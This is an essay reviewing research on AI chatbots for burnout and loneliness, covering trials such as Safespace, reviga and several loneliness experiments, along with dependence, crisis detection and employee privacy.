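Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, tested a chatbot built on GPT-4 with students visiting a Swiss university's counselling service. Counsellors offered it to 100 students, excluding those at high risk. Of the 100, 42 completed the first survey, 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse, and six completed the final survey. The researchers could not send reminders because they had promised anonymity and collected no email addresses.

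Before they started, 39 of the 42 students said they trusted the chatbot to protect their privacy, and 27 expected it to be helpful. Fewer than half then used it, though privacy concerns were probably not the reason. Those who used it were most active late at night and early in the morning, and some found it useful for reflecting between counselling sessions. Pinna and colleagues planned to measure changes in mental health with the final survey, but it received only six responses, too few to tell whether the chatbot worked. They also randomly assigned students to two or four weeks of access, but the two-week group was too small for a useful comparison.

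A single conversation may suit busy people better. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of an American technology company each discussed one stressful situation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. It asked 11 questions in a fixed order, first about what had happened, then about what they thought and felt, and finally about other ways of seeing the situation. The researchers instructed it not to suggest its own interpretation.

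Immediately after answering the chatbot's 11 questions, people rated the situation as less stressful, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. There was no comparison group, so answering the same questions on a form might have helped just as much. Feeling less stressed about one problem also does not mean that burnout will fall.

Taipei Medical University has registered a trial that should be more informative. *On-Demand AI Support Via LINE-Based GPT Assistant to Improve Emotional Resilience* describes a plan to recruit 120 nurses and measure their burnout before and after four weeks. Half will get daily supportive messages and can talk to a GPT assistant. The rest will get messages on the same themes but no assistant. Enrolment is about to begin, according to the registry entry, which contains no results.

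The design is good because both groups receive daily support, so a difference between them would be evidence that conversation itself helps. All nurses on a ward will be in the same group, which should stop those with the assistant from sharing it with nurses in the other group. But with 120 nurses on about 18 wards, the trial can probably detect only an effect of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily miss a smaller effect of a GPT assistant on burnout.

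### Digital programmes that are not chatbots

The best burnout result for a digital tool comes from reviga, a self-guided online programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. *A randomized controlled trial of an interactive digital therapeutic for stress* (Rischer, Betz and colleagues, 2025) randomised 290 adults with significant stress and burnout. All could continue their usual treatment, and 147 also got reviga.

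After three months, burnout was 0.31 standard deviations lower in the reviga group, with an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.54, estimated from the group sizes. A randomly chosen person using reviga would have lower burnout than a randomly chosen person without it about 59% of the time. Stress, anxiety, quality of life and functioning at work also improved, and the effects were larger after six months. The number of sick days did not change.

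This effect on burnout is about three times the estimate for Vitalk, but the difference does not show that conversation makes a programme less effective. Participants in the reviga trial had sought help for serious stress, whereas Vitalk's users were health workers in general, many of whom had little burnout to reduce. The reviga trial also ran longer, and its analysis included everyone randomised, not only those who finished. The two intervals overlap, so the true effects could be similar.

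Some of reviga's researchers work for GAIA, a Hamburg company that develops digital therapies, so an independent trial would make the result more convincing. The Korean apps that chose programmes for nurses, including the one tested by Kim and colleagues, had less consistent results.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot adds anything by putting the same exercises into a chatbot and an ordinary online course, then randomly assigning people to one or the other. Until someone does this, an employer choosing a digital programme for burnout has better evidence for reviga than for any of these chatbots.

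### Treating the worker or changing the work

A chatbot may help an overworked nurse sleep or stop dwelling on a mistake, but it cannot give her fewer patients, hire a colleague or shorten her shift. It also takes up her time. Vitalk's users spent an average of 10.4 hours in the app over eight weeks. If overwork is what exhausts her, any benefit may fade when she stops using the chatbot, because she will still be overworked.

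In the Malawi data, staff at the largest hospitals scored 2.02 points higher for burnout than staff in primary care, after adjustment for age, job and other factors. This difference is more than three times the estimated effect of Vitalk. It suggests that working conditions could affect burnout more than an app, although the comparison is not an experiment and different people may choose to work in different places.

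Lipsova and colleagues similarly say that tackling burnout would mostly mean reducing stressors at work, yet most programmes try to make the individual more resilient. They recommend using chatbots alongside workplace changes, such as lighter workloads and more flexible hours.

The main reply is that people can feel better even if their jobs stay the same. Reviga reduced burnout without requiring employers to change anything. An exhausted nurse may also be unable to wait the years it could take her hospital to recruit more staff.

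Relieving symptoms might even make work easier. In the longitudinal studies that Guthier and colleagues pooled, burnout predicted later job stress better than job stress predicted later burnout. A rested teacher may plan her lessons faster and argue less with her colleagues, and so have fewer problems the following week. But those studies mostly followed people through ordinary changes in their work, so they do not show that a hospital would gain little by reducing an extreme workload.

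A chatbot can probably help more when its user has more control over the work. A doctoral student who plans her week with a chatbot might decide to drop a side project or ask for a later deadline, but a nurse can learn the same planning skills and still have no say over how many patients arrive.

AI can also take over some of the work. *Passive AI Detection of Stress and Burnout Among Frontline Workers* describes a five-week pilot in which ChatGPT drafted replies to patients' messages for 162 clinicians. The clinicians reported less mental burden and less exhaustion, although they did not save a significant amount of time. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch.

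The evidence that AI for medical records reduces burnout is also uncertain. *A Scoping Review of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Physician Burnout* covers eight studies of such AI and concludes that it could do much to reduce burnout, but needs further development. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools two studies of AI that takes notes during appointments. Mental demand fell by an average of 1.29 standard deviations, but the interval ranges from a fall of 3.64 to a rise of 1.07, so the true effect could be an increase or a decrease.

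An employer may prefer a chatbot to any of these changes because it is cheap and doesn't require changing the rota. Kleinau and colleagues recommend that employers pay for such apps and also provide enough staff, equipment and supplies. A hospital that offers its nurses a chatbot should track overtime and unfilled posts as well as burnout scores. Otherwise, managers could treat a small improvement in the scores as a reason not to reduce the workload.

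## Risks of relying on a chatbot for support

A chatbot that does little for burnout can still harm people who rely on it too much. Suppose an exhausted doctoral student has been talking to one for a few months. Its replies are kind and sensible, so she assumes it knows more about exhaustion than it does, and soon she talks to it most evenings. When she asks whether she might be depressed, it tells her she probably needs a holiday, and she cancels her doctor's appointment. She has also stopped ringing her friends, because by the time she thinks of calling them, she has already told the chatbot about her day.

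Every step in this story is plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Step | What supports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She overrates the chatbot | A counselling chatbot with a woman's photograph seemed more competent when it claimed to have suffered | Experiment |
| She turns to it more often | People who trust a chatbot more are also more dependent on it | Correlation |
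| She follows poor advice | Users describe acting on a chatbot's advice, but not how often it was wrong | Inference |
| She puts off seeing a professional | Some users dismiss a chatbot's suggestion to see a doctor | Inference |
| She withdraws from people | Adults whom researchers asked to confide in AI every day ate more dinners alone | Experiment |

None of the studies used for this table followed the same people from the first step to the last, so the people who overrate a chatbot may not be the ones who stop seeing their friends.

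### Trust, heavy use and dependence

Trust and dependence tend to go together, but it is unclear which comes first. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. The conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended, which made nine combinations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

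The assigned voice and topic had no significant effects. If the groups were about equal in size, comparing any two of the three modes had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, so an engaging voice probably does not make people much more dependent within a month. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), reported effects of voice and topic, and some news coverage still relies on that version.

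People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they used. Those who trusted it more, or found it more appealing as company, were also more dependent on it. These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign people's levels of trust or use. Loneliness may lead someone to talk to a chatbot for longer. Someone who already depends on a chatbot also has a reason to say she trusts it, since otherwise she would have to admit depending on something untrustworthy.

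People can depend on a chatbot without being addicted to it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that did not show either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But a chatbot can harm people who have not formed a habit, for example if an exhausted nurse follows its bad advice once.

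### Four experiments on loneliness

Burnt-out people may already be keeping their distance from colleagues, so it matters whether a chatbot replaces their remaining human contact. The MIT and OpenAI experiment could not show whether this happens, because everyone in it used a chatbot. Three other experiments included people who did not use a chatbot or stopped using one.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study of 296 first-semester university students. The researchers randomly assigned them to spend two weeks texting another first-year student, writing one sentence a day in a journal or talking to Sam, a chatbot they had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness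 Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students reported less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students could receive support from Sam but had no chance to give any back. A simpler explanation may be that some students paired with a person felt less lonely because they had made a friend on campus. Metko writes in a summary of the study that these pairs met in person at the beginning, so they were hardly strangers.

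Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. They asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants. The conversations also increased depressed feelings, lowered satisfaction with life and led people to eat more dinners alone, even though participants found the conversations pleasant.

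The study plan for *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) allowed for two possibilities. Talking to AI might help people sort out their worries and return to their friends in a better mood, or it might keep them dwelling on their problems and replace time with other people. The plan also included a correction for testing many outcomes, which makes it less likely that the results are due to chance.

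The harm could still be slight, even if it is statistically significant. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish the study, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would be lonelier than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52% of the time.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension to block the websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people face to face. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group.

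Most of these people did not use ChatGPT for support, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships and personal reflection. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. A student who asks ChatGPT how to lay out a thesis chapter may likewise miss an in-person conversation in which she would have mentioned how tired she was.

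Zhao's results warrant some caution because 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. An analysis that allowed for this difference gave similar results. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed those who relied on AI most.

| Experiment | What people did | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
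| Fang and colleagues, 981 people | Used one of nine versions of a chatbot for four weeks | The other versions | No significant difference |
| British Columbia, 296 students | Talked daily to a supportive chatbot for two weeks | Texting a peer, or a journal | Fell as little as with the journal, less than with a peer |
| Fréget and colleagues, 12,365 adults | Had daily personal conversations with AI for 28 days | Carrying on as usual | Rose |
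| Zhao and colleagues, 625 ChatGPT users | Gave up AI assistants for two weeks | Giving them up for one day | Fell |

None of these results supports using a chatbot as a remedy for loneliness, but they differ on whether using one does harm. The British Columbia researchers stress that their study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier, whereas the French study found that they do.

The comparison groups may explain the difference. The French study compared confiding in AI with doing nothing new, while the Canadian students who did not text anyone had to write about themselves. If daily reflection leads people to dwell on their problems, using a chatbot could look harmful compared with doing nothing new, but not compared with keeping a journal. The French result might then be due to the daily confiding rather than the AI. Adding a third group that kept a diary to the French study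 would have helped to separate these two explanations.

The Canadian study also had only about 99 students in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the effect in France may have been several times smaller. First-year students tend to make friends as the term goes on, so the 2% fall with the chatbot might be less than they would have experienced without it.

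### A year of chatbot use

Loneliness may also lead people to chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, surveying them four times. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they later felt more emotionally isolated, though this result came from a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict any later change, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

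Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and of similar size in both directions, and he cautioned against calling them a spiral. Another factor, such as burnout, could lead people both to see their friends less and to use a chatbot more. A teacher who is burning out may stop seeing her friends because she is exhausted, and start talking to a chatbot because she cannot sleep.

### AI dependence and academic burnout

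In *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,623 Chinese students once and found that those who were more dependent on AI also tended to be more burnt out (*r* = 0.34). The questionnaire measured reliance on AI for thinking and decisions, with items such as worry about falling behind on tasks without it, but did not measure reliance on AI for emotional support.

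The researchers suggest that stressed students hand their work to AI and gain less experience of mastering anything, so they lose confidence and burn out. It is at least as easy to imagine burnout coming first, with a student asking AI to write an essay because she is too exhausted to begin it.

Stress could also produce both. It correlated at 0.26 with AI dependence and at 0.59 with burnout. Among students under equal stress, the correlation between dependence and burnout would be:

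(0.34 − 0.26 × 0.59) / √[(1 − 0.26²)(1 − 0.59²)] = 0.24

Stress therefore accounts for some of the link but not all of it.

AI dependence explains little of the connection between stress and burnout, even if the researchers have the order of causes right. In their model, the total effect of stress on burnout was 0.788. Of this, 0.064 ran through AI dependence alone and 0.007 through dependence followed by lower confidence. The second path, which the abstract emphasises, is less than 1% of the total. The method assumes the order of causes, so it cannot show that the order is correct.

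Zhao's experiment provides slight evidence that AI weakens people's sense of competence. Two weeks after the break from AI ended, people who had stopped using it for two weeks felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent than those who had stopped for one day. However, the difference had not been significant when the break ended, and the later survey reached only 442 of the 625 participants. Researchers should try to repeat this result with people who have burnout.

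### What a single session cannot detect

Feeling better right after a conversation can hide the lack of any lasting benefit. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reached a much more favourable conclusion than the studies above, perhaps because they measured loneliness sooner. People felt less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, by about as much as after talking to a person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend*. In another of their experiments, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day for a week. Ratings fell by an average of 16 points among those who used a companion daily, one of the researchers wrote in To Vima.

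These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Canadian ones. Sam also improved students' mood in the short term, but after two weeks the students who used it were no less lonely than those with journals.

The Delft experiment lasted only about half an hour, which is long enough for a student to form an impression of a chatbot but not to become dependent on it, delay treatment or drift away from friends. The researchers also asked everyone to talk to M, so they could not see who would have come back unprompted. Trust may change with use, for instance if a chatbot gives good advice for a month and then makes a serious mistake.

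Small studies also miss rare harms. If one user in 100 were harmed in a single session, a study of 35 people would have a 70% chance of including no harmed users. Finding no harm among 35 people is compatible with a true rate as high as 8%.

### What users say helps and harms

Regular users mostly say chatbots help them. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) screened 4,387 people in April 2024 and found 270 who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support. Of these, 37% rated it very helpful, 36% helpful and 26% a little helpful, while one person found it no help at all. The researchers excluded anyone who had used it this way only once or twice, so the sample left out most people who tried it and disliked it.

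Users valued quick, practical answers and the feeling that someone had listened. Many also liked being able to complain without burdening a friend. One woman talked to ChatGPT when she felt suicidal, because she could not tell anyone in her life without worrying them.

Some users found the replies generic or cold, and some felt more alone afterwards. One woman said she "felt like a loser" for turning to a program. Chatbots may spare people the embarrassment of confiding in a person, but some people may be embarrassed to use one.

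Some users act on a chatbot's advice. One man said he had followed ChatGPT's advice and his marks had improved. Such accounts cannot show how often people follow bad advice, because users may never find out that it was bad. Several users asked ChatGPT for a diagnosis, which is risky for someone whose apparent burnout may be depression.

It is harder to tell whether chatbots delay professional help. About 58% of Luo's participants were in therapy or had been, as were 42 of the 73 Belgian students in the survey by Bernaerts and colleagues. So for many people a chatbot does not replace a first visit to a professional, though it might replace a return visit. Most of those students had not told their therapist about the chatbot, so the therapist could not correct what it said. A chatbot can also lead people to get help sooner, as the screening chatbot at the University of California, San Francisco,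 may have done.

### Recognising a crisis

Delay in getting help is most dangerous when the user is thinking of suicide. Even a chatbot that can interpret free text cannot determine from "I can't do this any more" alone whether the user means their job or their life. Burnt-out people often say such things, which makes a real warning easy to miss.

A chatbot that reacts to every ambiguous remark refers many people to crisis services unnecessarily. Suppose 10,000 people talk to one about exhaustion, and 100 of them are having suicidal thoughts. If the chatbot correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 297 (3%) of the other 9,900, it refers 387 people to a crisis service, and fewer than a quarter of them need one. Making it less sensitive would reduce the unnecessary referrals but miss more of the people who are having suicidal thoughts.

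One of Luo's participants complained that ChatGPT "only told me to visit a doctor", and another found the same advice cold and official. Luo and colleagues note that built-in safeguards redirected users who mentioned suicidal thoughts, and think users took this for coldness in the chatbot itself. OpenAI has since replaced the versions participants used in 2024, so their complaints are not evidence of how its current models respond. But even when a chatbot correctly recognises a crisis, its response can drive the user away.

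When a user makes an ambiguous remark, it would often be better for the chatbot to ask what she means than to send a crisis service's telephone number at once. If she says that she is thinking of suicide, the chatbot can refer her and keep talking while she makes the call. Tests of crisis responses should therefore include ambiguous remarks spread over several evenings as well as single explicit messages. They should also measure whether people contact the service, because a correct referral does not protect people who ignore it.

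The best safeguard may be a person who follows up, as Vickybot's researchers did by telephone. An employer that offers a chatbot to all its staff needs a similar arrangement, because the chatbot will also reach people with severe burnout, whom the Czech researchers excluded from their pilot for safety.

### When the employer supplies the chatbot

A chatbot that lets an employer identify workers in danger can also expose those who are struggling. A nurse might tell it that she made a mistake because she was tired, or that she wants to resign. If her manager could read this, she might lose a promotion. Even a record of her logging in at three in the morning would reveal something about her health.

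Employers often promise to look only at group averages, but averages can expose individuals. Suppose a ward has 20 nurses with an average burnout score of 40.0 on the full Oldenburg inventory, where the maximum is 64. A new nurse joins, the others' scores stay the same, and the average rises to 41.0. Her manager can work out her score:

21 × 41 − 20 × 40 = 61

The manager knows that the new nurse's score is close to the top of the scale, even without seeing her answers. A rule against reporting on groups smaller than 20 would not have protected her. Rounding the averages to the nearest whole number would have helped, because with averages of 40 and 41 she could have any score from 41 to 64. Reporting averages once a year would also help, because more of the other scores would change between reports.

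Complete anonymity prevented Pinna and colleagues from sending reminders to students. A service with no contact details also cannot call someone who has described a suicide plan. One compromise is for an outside clinical provider to hold the contact details and use them only in an emergency. The employer would then pay for the service without learning who uses it.

Staff need to know how private a chatbot is before they type anything. If they wrongly believe that it is private, their trust is misplaced, even if its advice is good. If they suspect surveillance, they may say they are coping when they are not, and the chatbot will have little information on which to base its support.

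### The case for access

The main argument for support chatbots is that some people would otherwise have no support. Luo and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of Americans with a mental health disorder lack access to mental health services. In the survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, 63% of the students who used chatbots for their mental health gave constant availability as a reason, and 19% said chatbots were free or cheaper than a professional. Nearly half found a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person. This could mean that chatbots reach people who are too ashamed to confide in anyone, or that they help those people avoid trying to confide in someone.

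On this view, the average results from France are irrelevant. Most adults have somebody to have dinner with, and a daily conversation with AI can take time away from that person, but someone with no company has less to lose. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the Canadian study, accepts that AI companions might help more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

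PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial in which researchers randomly divided 120 severely lonely students into two groups. One group used Replika according to a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings and completing psychological assessments. The plan itself may have helped, and students who use a chatbot on their own will not have such a plan.

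Other evidence in favour of access is weaker than it looks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress, because 90% of one sample of users were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. This shows that lonely people use companions, but doesn't establish that they benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. This is also a correlation, and having few friends could explain both the low wellbeing and the companion use.

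The argument for using a chatbot is strongest when someone needs support and no one is available. A nurse who is awake after a bad shift, with a six-month wait for a therapist, may reasonably prefer a chatbot to nobody. But her hospital could introduce her to another nurse on the same rota and suggest that they text each other. This would cost almost nothing and, if the Canadian result holds for nurses, would do more for her loneliness than a chatbot would.
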